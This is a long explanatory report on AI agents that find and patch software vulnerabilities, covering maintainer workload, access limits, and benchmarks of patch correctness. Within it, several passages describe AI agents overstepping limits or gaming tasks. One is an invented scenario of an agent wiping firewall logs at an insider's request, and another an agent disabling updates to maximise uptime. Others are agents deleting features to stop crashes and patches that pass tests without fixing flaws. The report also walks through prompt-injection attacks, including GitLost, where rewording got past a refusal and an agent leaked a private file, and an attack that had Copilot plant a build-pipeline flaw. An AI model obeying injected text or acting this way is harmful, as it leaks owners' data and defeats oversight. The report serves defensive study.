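The number of patches is in dispute. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts it at 217, with only 15 new fixes since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German technology site, traces the difference to what is counted. VulnCheck's number covers ledger entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic's 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Anthropic's total was 421 in September, so by its measure maintainers fixed about 208 more flaws over the next two months. VulnCheck sells vulnerability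 data, and it chose the harsher measure. But Schneier could fairly point out that nobody outside Anthropic can reconstruct the 629 from the ledger.

### Not enough experts

The main objection to expert approval is that it uses experts' time, the scarcest resource in the process. Trail of Bits found in its first week that discovering bugs had become the easy part, and that the hard part was now confirming them, rating them and writing a patch that a maintainer would accept. This work requires people who know the code, and most projects have few of them. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

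Checking reports takes up maintainers' time, as curl's experience shows. In May, the project received five findings from Mythos Preview that Anthropic considered confirmed. After hours of checking, the maintainers concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. According to KIberblick, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues since October 26, because of what the project calls an "avalanche" of reports. Maintainers no longer have to handle each of these reports confidentially, but the flaws become public before anyone has fixed them.

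Other projects have written rules for AI contributions. According to Kilian and Ingram, many of these rules are meant to limit the work of reviewing them. A project that bars AI-written code still gets bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, but its maintainers have to write the fixes themselves.

The review load is also uneven. Well over a hundred of the issues that Trail of Bits lists publicly are in one project, Scapy, a tool for building and reading network traffic. Scapy's maintainers have far more to read than the average across the 72 codebases.

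Some maintainers welcome the reports, even unreviewed ones. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, quoted by Pogorelec, called AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling" but said Anthropic's, including raw model output, were as good as people's and sometimes better. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes a scanning effort in which every maintainer who got in touch offered to check the AI's findings themselves. These projects are probably not typical, because OpenSSL has a company behind it and the PHP maintainers had volunteered. Anthropic seems to agree, since its *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

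Maintainers will also soon have less time to patch flaws before details are published. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and after 45 days otherwise, instead of the current 90. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and unreviewed reports from OSS Scanner carry no deadline unless Anthropic later validates them. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, which is within the 30-day limit, but that average presumably leaves out unpatched flaws, which were the majority.

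### Does a ready patch save time?

Supporters of expert approval reply that experts have less work to do when a report comes with a patch. Reading a few changed lines should take less time than finding the cause and writing the fix. The OSS-Fuzz service is based on this reasoning, and some maintainers agree with it. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits wrote that the findings were all correct and came with working patches that "only needed minor tweaks". Another was just as pleased but expected to need a while to get through them all.

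Trail of Bits doesn't name these maintainers, and it chose which of their statements to publish, so the statements are weaker evidence than the patches' high merge rate of 70%. Before a maintainer saw one of those patches, a paid specialist had spent days on the codebase, discarded the false findings and often discussed the fix with the project. The merge rate therefore shows that maintainers accept patches prepared this way, but it is little evidence of how they would treat patches that come straight from an agent.

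Maintainers don't always need someone else to write a patch. When Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours. Writing the code and having humans approve it added almost no delay. By contrast, OpenAI's October 2026 post *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work on critical flaws in the programming language PHP. PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release, while outside companies helped prepare protections before the flaws became public. A ready-made patch would have removed only part of that work. The security company Wiz had independently found the same flaws, so attackers might have found them too.

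Evidence may save a maintainer more time than a patch does. Arapov said that when a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can verify it immediately and the job is mostly done. Maintainers can also write down some of what only an expert knows, such as which inputs the project treats as hostile and which failures it considers serious. Trail of Bits found that its models produced far fewer false findings when they had access to the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects. Without such help, models miss much of this knowledge, as their severity ratings show. In Garrity's comparison of flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the projects' maintainers agreed on only 51.3%.

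Companies that fix their own code seem to patch vulnerabilities much faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning and patching tool for businesses, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. A person remained in charge, since according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, nothing ships without the customer's approval. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies having their own developers, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private coordination. The comparison is rough, because the companies' flaws may have been easier to fix and nobody outside has checked the fixes. Still, it suggests requiring approval is practical where companies pay someone to give it.

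For open source, expert approval of every patch means paying for people's time. Patch the Planet does this, but each codebase takes a week of an engineer's work, and it has reached 72 codebases, while Anthropic has sent reports to 680 projects. Anthropic's new Defender Advantage Fund provides $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help maintainers secure their software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits pay for more scanning and more patches, but not for maintainers' time to read those patches.

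## The case for limiting what the agent can read and change

Even a maintainer who approves every patch does not see what the agent did before writing it, such as reading the report, searching the code and running commands. If text in the report led the agent to copy a password out of the build system and post it somewhere, the harm would be done before the review. Some security engineers therefore consider speed and review less important than limiting the agent's access. They assume that anyone whose text the agent reads may be able to manipulate it, so they give it only permissions whose misuse they could tolerate.

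GitHub limits what the agent can read and change in Agentic Workflows, a product it launched in February 2026. The product runs an AI agent inside GitHub Actions, the service many projects use for continuous integration. In *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will abuse whatever channels it has.

Governments give similar advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. In one of its invented scenarios, a company lets an agent that installs security updates write anywhere on the company's devices. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Reviewing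 the patch would not have saved the logs, since the patch itself may have no faults.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

In a prompt injection, someone puts text into material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. The name echoes SQL injection, an old attack on website databases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection can be fixed.

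Suppose a website looks up customers by name. If its code inserts the visitor's text directly into a database command, a visitor can type part of a command and change what the database does. The fix is to send the command and the name separately. The database then interprets the command without looking at the name, so nothing in the name can change what the command means.

A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token from everything before it. When an agent works on the image library's overflow, that sequence contains the operator's instruction to fix the flaw, the library's source code and a stranger's bug report. Developers can put markers around the report and train the model to disregard any instructions inside them, which makes attacks fail more often. But the markers are also tokens, and they work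 only as well as the model has been trained to follow them, because nothing outside the model enforces them.

David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges for them. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix it in language models. That is an expert's judgement about current models, and a different design might prove it wrong, but anyone deploying an agent now has to use the models that exist.

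Partial defences also help less against an attacker than against random errors, because an attacker can keep trying. Opening another issue takes almost no effort, and a filter that blocks known phrases will miss new ones. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports injection attempts in public repositories whose workflows used AI tools from several vendors. Official standards still lag behind. In January 2026, according to MeriTalk, the US standards body NIST was asking companies how they secure their agents, which it warned might be susceptible to hijacking.

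David C relays a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. On an open-source project, a stranger can read the code and open a pull request but can't merge one. Under the rule, an agent working from a stranger's report can therefore propose patches. Auto-merge breaks the rule because it lets a stranger's text influence code that enters the project without approval from anyone entitled to merge it.

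The rule is harder to follow inside a company. A customer who reports a bug usually has no right to see the source code, but the agent needs to see it to fix the bug. So the company has to let the agent read more than the customer could, and make up for this by limiting where the information can go and what the agent can change.

### What each limit prevents

Suppose the agent learns of the image library's overflow from a public issue that also contains an injected instruction, and the model obeys it. The harm depends on what the system around the model lets it read and change.

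Under GitHub's default design, the agent has read-only access to the project. It can write a patch, but the patch waits in a queue until the agent has finished. A separate job, with its own permissions, then checks the patch and submits it. The project's owners decide beforehand what kinds of change this job may submit and how many, for example three pull requests per run. A manipulated agent therefore can't rewrite the project's code directly or flood its maintainers with junk pull requests. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a further automatic scan of queued patches for malicious code, which is useful against crude sabotage but can't stop sabotage it fails to recognise.

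Owners can also restrict what the agent reads. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that shows a code review agent only material the project has already merged. An agent that sorts incoming issues can't use a setting this strict, because it has to read what outsiders write. A remediation agent has the same problem when a person writes the report, but less of one with OSS-Fuzz, which generates its reports automatically. Even then, an attacker can put instructions in a code comment or in a component the company copied from elsewhere, so Czarniak, in Mandiant's July 2026 guidance, advises companies to treat their own code as untrusted input.

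#### Secrets and the network

In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, every program on the machine can read the passwords and access keys, so a manipulated agent could collect them and use them elsewhere. To prevent this, GitHub runs the agent in a container, a closed-off part of the machine, and keeps the keys outside it. Even the key for the agent's own language model is held by a separate program, which passes the agent's requests to the model.

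Microsoft researchers found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could read the key a GitHub workflow used for Anthropic's models, and potentially other credentials. Anthropic has since blocked access to the sensitive files involved. That closes one route to the keys, but an agent with no keys in its workspace can't leak them at all. The container also limits accidents. Czarniak notes that if the model mistakenly generates a destructive command, the damage stays inside the container.

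Some part of the system still needs permission to open the pull request. Czarniak recommends a token that expires quickly and works only for the repository and branch under review. Someone who stole it could briefly interfere with one branch of the image library but couldn't use it on the company's other software. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* likewise favors credentials that the system replaces automatically.

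A firewall that allows only a short list of destinations makes it harder to send stolen data out. It can't prevent every leak, because a manipulated agent can put private data in an output it is permitted to produce, such as a comment on a public issue. GitHub therefore filters the agent's queued text for secrets before publishing it. A filter can look for text that resembles a password, but confidential source code and customer names are harder to catch because they have no standard format.

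#### Approval, tests and build files

An agent that can approve its own pull request can in effect merge its changes automatically. Czarniak recommends that each agent have its own machine identity, tied to a responsible person, and that a human engineer review its pull requests before merging. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors add that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval, and that an agent must never be able to change its own permissions. They allow several agents to jointly approve an action of moderate risk, but this seems weak protection against prompt injection if all the agents read the same malicious issue.

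Tests need protection even when nobody is attacking. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require reboots. A remediation agent could take a similar shortcut if it can edit the tests it has to pass.

Build files are more dangerous, because continuous integration runs whatever they contain, often with access to keys that the agent lacks. Khan, in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, tricked GitHub's Copilot agent into adding a flaw to a project's build pipeline that an outsider could then trigger. The attack required only that the outsider write a feature request that a maintainer would assign to Copilot. An agent that can edit build files could therefore expose secrets even if they are kept out of its workspace.

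#### Logs

Logs limit how long any of this goes unnoticed, but they don't prevent it. GitHub records the agent's traffic at the firewall, its requests to the model and its use of tools. Czarniak wants a permanent record of which model version proposed a fix, which tests the fix passed and who approved it. David C suggests watching for failed actions, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the early attempts may leave traces. These measures work only if the agent can't alter the logs, so under the joint guidance it has no write access to them and a person must approve any request to delete them.

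Logs are the weakest of these limits. According to the joint guidance, agents produce huge, repetitive logs and can act faster than people can monitor. A manipulated agent also acts under its own valid identity, so its log entries look normal.

### GitLost

In July 2026, the security company Noma published *GitLost* (Levi), which demonstrates what happens when one of these limits is missing. The agent ran on GitHub Agentic Workflows in a public repository, and its workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and text and could reply with a comment. It also had standing read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

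Noma's researchers opened an issue in the public repository, where anyone could open one. An automatic process assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent followed the instructions hidden in the issue's text, fetched the README file (a project's introductory page) from a private repository and another from a public one, and posted both in a public comment. The attack did not require a password, code or access to the private repository.

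The agent had guardrails against this kind of leak. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model refused the original instruction but obeyed after a small change in wording. Levi had repeatedly tested variations, as a real attacker would.

All the repositories belonged to Noma, so nobody lost anything. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the agent also tried a third repository, which had no README to leak. The demonstration proves that the route existed, but not how many organisations had left it open.

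Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights puts more of the blame on the workflow's excessive permissions, which seems right. According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agent can't read other repositories unless somebody supplies a token that gives it access. With the default setting, the agent couldn't have published a private file even if it had followed all of the issue's instructions. Noma's proposed remedy also concerned access. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the company suggested adding a warning to GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories, and that GitHub had not added the warning when the story came out.

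There are still good reasons to give a remediation agent such a token. A company that maintains the image library may have a dozen private programs that use it, and an agent that can read them will write a better patch. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes the problem as a mismatch between the agent's permissions, which covered the whole organisation, and its inputs, which could come from anyone on the internet.

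Levi also uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. More than a year earlier, Willison had applied it in *GitHub MCP Exploited* to a very similar attack, in which a malicious public issue led an agent to reveal its user's private information. Removing any one of the three stops the leak. A remediation agent usually has to read strangers' reports, so the practical choices are to confine it to one repository or to have a person check whatever it publishes. A firewall would not have stopped GitLost, because the agent was allowed to post the comment that leaked the data. Keeping passwords out of the workspace would not have helped either, because the agent leaked an ordinary document.

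### What the limits cost

GitHub acknowledges a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility" in keeping secrets away from agents. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and much of the machine's existing setup. Rebuilding this setup inside the agent's container would duplicate work and require a longer list of permitted network destinations. As a compromise, GitHub lets the agent read the host machine's files but not change them, and hides selected parts of the file system. The agent can still read more than it could in a bare container, and the protection depends on someone choosing correctly what to hide.

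Stricter limits can make a manipulated agent less dangerous, but they could also leave an agent that hasn't been manipulated unable to do its job, or more likely to write a bad patch. To reproduce the image library's crash, the agent has to build the library with a sanitizer, and the build may download other components. If the firewall blocks the download, the agent can't run the crashing file and has to guess at a fix from the code alone. If it can't read the programs that use the library, it may not learn that some of them depend on transparent pictures.

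The ban on editing tests also stops the agent from adding a test for the flaw, which a good security fix normally includes. A project could let the agent add tests but not change or delete existing ones. Build files are harder to deal with because they sometimes contain the flaw, and then a person has to fix it.

Neither GitHub nor Czarniak gives figures for how many flaws these limits stop an agent from fixing, so the loss is hard to estimate. Under the joint guidance, that loss is acceptable in principle, because organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. They should also use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would rule out most security patching.

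The Australian Signals Directorate doesn't seem to want that result. In July 2026, it urged organisations to adopt AI-enabled security tools, verify their results and act before attackers do, and it described systems that find and fix weaknesses. The two pieces of advice are consistent if proposing a patch counts as low-risk and deploying it does not. The joint guidance also recommends widening an agent's access in stages as test results justify it, and narrowing it again after failures. This is a sensible way to find out which limits the agent can work within, although good results on ordinary reports are weak evidence of how it will handle hostile ones.

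### Permissions do not make a patch correct

The agent needs almost no privileges to make the patch that cuts the image row short. It has to read the library, edit one file and open a pull request, and it can do this without secrets, a network connection or changes to any test. These are all ordinary actions, so the logs will show nothing unusual.

A false report can get past these limits in the same way. The mistaken report to curl contained no injected instruction, and even a tightly confined agent could have acted on it without exceeding its permissions.

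Czarniak accepts that AI-written patches can still break things in production after isolation, testing and human review, and recommends automatic rollback to the previous version. But rollback depends on somebody noticing a failure, and users won't notice when a patch only partly fixes a vulnerability.

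## Patches that pass every check and leave the flaw

Agents write more correct patches than they did in 2025, but the usual automatic checks still accept many wrong ones. If those checks could reliably tell a good patch from a bad one, a project could merge whatever passed, and the people who want fast patching, expert approval or strict limits would have much less to disagree about.

### Why tests cannot prove a fix

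A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with an expected answer. Nearly every program accepts vastly more inputs than even a thousand tests would cover, so tests only sample its behaviour. A flaw that reaches users is usually one that the sample missed.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, treats a patch that passes an incomplete set of tests as only plausible, not necessarily correct. According to the review, novice programmers also write patches that fit the tests too closely, so the problem is not unique to AI.

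A small example shows how little the checks can reveal. Suppose the image library stores pictures in strips of 16 rows. A picture can have up to 64 rows, which makes four strips, and this function notes the row where each strip begins:

```c
int start[4];                      /* first row of each strip */

int find_strips(int height)        /* height is from 1 to 64 */
{
    int count = height / 16 + 1;   /* number of strips */
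    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        start[i] = 16 * i;
    return count;
}
```

Integer division in C drops the remainder. For a 40-row picture, 40 / 16 gives 2, and adding 1 correctly counts the partial strip after the two full ones. But when the height is a multiple of 16, there is no partial strip, and the function counts one too many. A 32-row picture gets three strips instead of two, which is wrong but doesn't damage memory. A 64-row picture gets five instead of four, and the fifth number is written just past the end of the array, which is an off-by-one buffer overflow.

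The project's tests use pictures of 10, 40 and 50 rows, and the function is right for all of them. A fuzzer then finds the crash at 64 rows. Here are three patches an agent might write:

```c
/* Correct the calculation */
int count = (height + 15) / 16;

/* Enlarge the buffer */
int start[5];

/* Return early, before the loop */
if (count > 4) return 0;
```

| Check | Correct the calculation | Enlarge the buffer | Return early |
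|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Existing tests (10, 40 and 50 rows) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Replay of the 64-row picture | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Every height from 1 to 64, watching for crashes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| New test: 64 rows make 4 strips | Pass | Fail (5 strips) | Fail (0 strips) |
| New test: 32 rows make 2 strips | Pass | Fail (3 strips) | Fail (3 strips) |

A fuzzer can normally try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Here, even if it tried all 64 heights, the function wouldn't crash with any of the patches, so more fuzzing of this function can't distinguish between them.

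The larger buffer does not correct the miscount. The function now reports a fifth strip that begins below the last row of the picture. If the code that draws the strips uses this count without checking it, it will read memory beyond the picture, and the patch will have replaced one memory error with another. The early return prevents the overflow, but the library can no longer open pictures of the maximum height, and 32-row pictures still get one strip too many.

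A project that compared each patch's output with the old program's and treated any difference as a mistake would reject the only good patch. The larger buffer and the early return give the same answers as the old code at every height that didn't crash before. The corrected calculation gives different answers at 16, 32 and 48 rows, because the old answers were wrong.

Catching the bad patches requires someone to supply the right answer, as the two new tests do. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* describes a real case from the programming language PHP in which two patches stopped the same crash and passed the existing tests. One of them also rejected legitimate input, but only the developers' new test revealed this.

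### Team Atlanta's 630 patches

The most detailed count of how often agents write patches like these is in Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The team, which had won AIxCC, gave ten agent configurations crashes from the competition's 63 planted flaws. Each configuration paired one of four agent programs (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Copilot) with one of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that were current in February 2026.

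The agents received the code, the crashing input and the crash log, and ran with their default settings. Each had up to three attempts per crash. After every attempt, the test system compiled the patched program, ran the project's tests, replayed the crashing input and returned any errors to the agent. The team then read all 630 patches by hand and cross-checked 456 of them. It classed a patch as semantically incorrect if it passed every automatic check but either did not correctly fix the flaw or broke the program's intended behavior.

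The best configurations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), and the weakest fixed about 36 (57%). Among the patches that passed the automatic checks, about 20% were wrong in the best configurations and about 40% in the weakest.

At those rates, a configuration with 45 correct patches and a 20% error rate must have passed the checks on about 56 flaws, and one with 36 correct patches and a 40% error rate on about 60. The figures are rounded, and the best rates may not all belong to the same configuration. If they do, ranking the agents by automatic checks alone would have put the weakest above the best.

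Zhang, Park and colleagues provide the 2025 comparison. They ran Claude Code with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same flaws. Its patches passed the automatic checks on 53 flaws, of which reviewers accepted 33 and rejected 20 (38%). Most of the progress between the studies would not have shown up in the automatic checks, because the number of flaws with a passing patch rose only from 53 to about 56, while the number of wrong patches among them fell from 20 to about 11.

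The real improvement was probably larger. The 2025 agent ran three times on each flaw, and Zhang, Park and colleagues counted the flaw as fixed if any run produced a correct patch. Each 2026 configuration ran only once because reading the patches took so much work, so a difference of a few patches between two configurations could be luck. Some of the same people worked on both studies, which should have kept the grading consistent but also means the trend depends on one group's judgement.

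#### What was wrong with them

Team Atlanta found 145 semantically incorrect patches across all ten configurations. It sorted them by type of fault, and the counts add up to 155 because some patches had more than one.

| Fault | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes or breaks normal behaviour | 55 | A correct check for a missing value also returns early and skips later work |
| Treats the symptom and not the cause | 38 | The patch resets a bad pointer where the program crashed, but not where the pointer should get its value |
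| Guard too weak or incomplete | 28 | A new size limit still allows huge amounts of memory |
| Wrong function or data type | 15 | The patch relies on a length that the sender of a network packet controls |
| Wrong kind of protection | 15 | The patch permits certain protocols in a feature that it should disable |
| Disputed | 4 | Reviewers could not agree whether the patch was correct |

Not all of these patches left users open to attack. The most common fault was damage to normal behaviour, and a patch with that fault may well have removed the vulnerability. Zhang, Park and colleagues describe a 2025 patch for the image library libavif that stopped the crash but gave the wrong colours at the edges, because it mishandled neighbouring pixels that the colour conversion depends on. Users might at least notice an error like this.

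In the next four rows, the vulnerability may remain after the patch. Team Atlanta mentions agents that enlarged a buffer without correcting the off-by-one calculation behind the overflow, as in the strips example. When a program looped endlessly, the 2025 agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions without fixing the cause.

Other mistakes came from not knowing which data to trust. Many agents made the packet-length mistake listed in the table when patching the same Wireshark flaw. Wireshark has both the length stated in a packet and the length it has verified, a difference that crash logs don't explain, and the agents used the stated length.

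### Choosing among several patches

The 145 wrong patches were for 34 of the 63 flaws, an average of just over four for each of those 34. Ten configurations had tried to fix each flaw, so another one might often have produced a correct patch. Team Atlanta therefore tested whether a model could pick the best patch from several.

The selector, Copilot running GPT-5.3 Codex, had to choose one patch from a set of three to ten for the same flaw. All of them had passed the automatic checks, but the selector was warned that some might still be wrong. The team already knew which patches were correct, so it could grade the choices without further review.

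On flaws with at least one wrong patch, the selector beat each individual agent at almost every number of candidates, and tied with the best agent at seven and eight. Three candidates worked best on average. One trial with eight did better by one patch, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of agents. Team Atlanta suspects that comparing patches side by side helps the selector because a bad patch tends to look convoluted next to a simple fix of the cause, but it did not test this explanation.

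Choosing among three agents gave only a small gain over the best single agent, but it is more useful than that gain suggests, because a project facing a new flaw doesn't know in advance which agent will be best.

Using different agents seems to help more than rerunning the same one. *PatchIsland* (2026) compared the two approaches and found that most agents had stopped producing new successful patches by their fifth run, while a mixture of agents repaired up to 87 vulnerabilities. For ordinary bugs, *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the best single system covered 396 of 500 tasks on a standard benchmark, and the pooled patches of several systems covered 443. Perfect selection from that pool would add 47 tasks, and a real selector will add fewer.

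A selector can't pick a correct patch if none of the candidates is correct. When every agent makes the same mistake, as many did with the Wireshark length, Team Atlanta's selector still has to choose one of the wrong patches. Letting it reject them all would help, but somebody would still have to write a correct patch.

### Tracing the cause first

Agents often go wrong before they write any code because they look for the flaw in the wrong place. Shen and colleagues examined patches by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for 300 known flaws. Codex edited a function named in the crash report in 81% of cases, including 64% of the 92 cases where the developers had fixed the flaw elsewhere.

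Kumushi, the agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, tries to find the cause before writing a patch. It first fuzzes the program for up to 12 hours, starting from the original crash, to collect other inputs that cause a crash. These usually reach the same defect by different routes. Kumushi records which functions run on each route and adds functions that handle the same data. It then ranks all these functions and gives the model the code of the top 20.

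The ranking favours functions that turn up in several independent kinds of evidence. Kumushi gives a function a score between 0 and 1 for each kind, and combines two scores *a* and *b* as 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). For example, a function that scores 0.85 because it appears in the crash report and 0.95 because it allocated and freed the memory involved has a combined score of 1 − 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.9925. A function that appears only in the crash report stays at 0.85.

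#### A tie that experts broke

The researchers tested Kumushi and Codex, both running GPT-5.2, on 178 flaws in C and C++ programs. The automatic grading replayed the crash, ran the project's tests, and then fuzzed each patched program for 12 hours. The fuzzing rejected 21 of Codex's patches and 23 of Kumushi's that had passed the replay and the tests. Codex passed on 153 flaws and Kumushi on 152, so the grading gave no reason to prefer either agent.

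People who read the patches tended to prefer Kumushi's to Codex's. Three graduate students, from a group of eight with experience in vulnerability research, judged each patch without knowing which agent had written it. They decided that 129 of Kumushi's passing patches fixed the root cause (85%), compared with 119 of Codex's (78%). This difference could still be chance, but the 144 flaws for which both agents had a passing patch provide stronger evidence. The students preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 of these and Codex's for 39, and called the other 37 equal. If the agents were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

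Expert judgement is also an imperfect measure, since two raters agreed on the better patch only 68% of the time on average. And none of these patches had crashed in 12 hours of fuzzing, so an attacker can't necessarily get around a patch that treats the symptom.

A flaw in libsndfile, a library for audio files, illustrates what the raters saw. A malformed file could state a block size that did not fit its number of channels, and the decoder would later write past the end of its buffer. Codex worked out the right check, rejecting such a file as soon as the library read its header. But after reading more of the code, it dropped most of that check and guarded the individual writes instead. Kumushi had the header-reading function at the top of its list and put the check there.

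Kumushi did worse on a flaw in mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language. The mistake was in mruby's compiler, but the crash came much later, when the compiled code ran. Nothing in Kumushi's evidence connected the two, so it added a guard where the crash occurred. Codex wrote a tool to display the compiled code, saw that one instruction had shifted by a byte, and traced the shift to the compiler.

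#### What the extra care costs

Kumushi's model use cost an average of $4.02 per flaw, compared with $0.86 for Codex. Over the whole set, the difference comes to about $56 for each additional root-cause fix, which is cheap compared with an engineer's time. But that figure excludes the fuzzing, which can delay the start of patching by up to 12 hours, a serious drawback if attackers already know about the flaw. Kumushi also made unrelated edits in 28% of its passing patches, compared with 22% for Codex, and a reviewer has to read those edits too.

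The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from tracing the cause. Kumushi's instructions included guidelines on what makes a good security fix, and Codex's did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from those guidelines, which would be easy to add to another agent's instructions.

### Stronger checks

Even among Kumushi's passing patches, 23 treated only the symptom, so better checks would still help. The simplest improvement is to test patches against more crashing inputs. In AIxCC, the team Shellphish fuzzed its patches for five minutes before submitting them, and the competition counted all of its submitted patches as accurate. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute this partly to the strict filtering and partly to the particular flaws Shellphish happened to patch.

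The success rates of the three best agents in the benchmark by Shen and colleagues fell from more than 97% to below 60% under fuller checks. Testing with extra crashing inputs alone lowered the rates to between 76% and 82%, and checks on normal behaviour caused the rest of the drop.

Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the stronger checks. In 41 of them, it added a guard near the crash that did not cover other routes to the same flaw. Some agents also stopped a crash by deleting the affected feature. To stop an overflow in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, one AIxCC system removed the entire block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

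Comparing the program's final output with that of a correctly patched version caught mistakes that every other check missed. Without this comparison, the agents' measured success rates would have been 8 percentage points higher on average. Eighteen of Codex's patches failed only this check, and the researchers read all 18 and found that they were wrong.

Shen and colleagues found that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check, or roughly 9 of 126, left the cause partly unfixed. If the 81 rejections were all deserved, the stronger checks stopped about nine in ten of Codex's bad patches. That would be a very good filter, but it needs a correct version to compare each patch with. For a new flaw, Shen and colleagues suggest comparing with the vulnerable version instead, but acknowledge that this can't allow for behaviour that a correct patch changes on purpose. This comparison rejects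 the good patch in the strips example.

More computing time helped Codex only slightly, raising its success rate from 59.2% to 61.5% when the budget increased from $5 to $25 per task. At the standard budget, all 11 agents failed on the same 67 of the 213 tasks.

#### Attacking the patched program

Attacking a patch can test it without a correct version for comparison. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) used one agent to write the fix and another to look for a new way to trigger the same flaw in the patched program. Each new trigger the second agent finds becomes a test that every later patch must pass. They tried this on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

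In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original attack. The share of runs that found a distinct weakness may be lower, because the system confirmed that each new attack worked but not that it differed in substance from earlier ones. With three other models, the agent got past such patches in 31% to 47% of runs.

The researchers tested the finished patches with their own attacks, which they kept from the agents. Of the attacks that the official fix stops, patches written in a single pass blocked 78.1% on average, and patches from the full method blocked 84.7%. The improvement was larger for attacks that still worked after the official fix, from 42.1% to 62.5%. People had written those official fixes, and in 14 cases the developers later closed the remaining gap, in one case nine and a half years after the first fix. The full method cost $2.09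 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for a single pass.

Most of this gain came from the repeated attacks. Giving the agent one working attack before it wrote the patch produced no statistically detectable improvement. For one flaw it made the patch worse, because the agent fixed only the route it had seen, while the single-pass agent had covered more routes.

This method looks for surviving vulnerabilities, so it does little to catch damage to normal behaviour, the most common fault in Team Atlanta's count. To catch that damage, Iranmanesh and colleagues relied on the projects' existing tests and then on two human reviewers, who looked for unintended changes and new security risks. Of the patches that had passed every automatic check, the reviewers rejected one of 99 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 of 92 with GPT-5.6-luna.

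## Why measured success rates differ

Published success rates for AI-written security patches range from about a quarter to about 90%, and the choice of model explains only part of the spread. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 57% of the tasks in Shen and colleagues' benchmark. When 1Password tested the same model alongside GPT-5.5, 26% of the patches were clean fixes. GPT-5.5 succeeded in half its runs on CVE-Bench, a set of 20 flaws that Gatti Pinheiro (2026) describes in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*. The researchers chose different flaws, gave the agents different information and tools, and counted different things as a fix.

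### What counts as a fix

The 90% comes from *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, in which Le, Shi and Xing of Northwestern University tested models' patches for 112 old bugs from 84 projects written in C/C++, Go and Rust. They replayed the proof-of-concept input against each patch, ran the project's existing tests, and then ran the tests the maintainers had added with their own fix. The table gives the percentage of bugs for which each model's patch passed.

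| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests | Maintainers' tests for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 |
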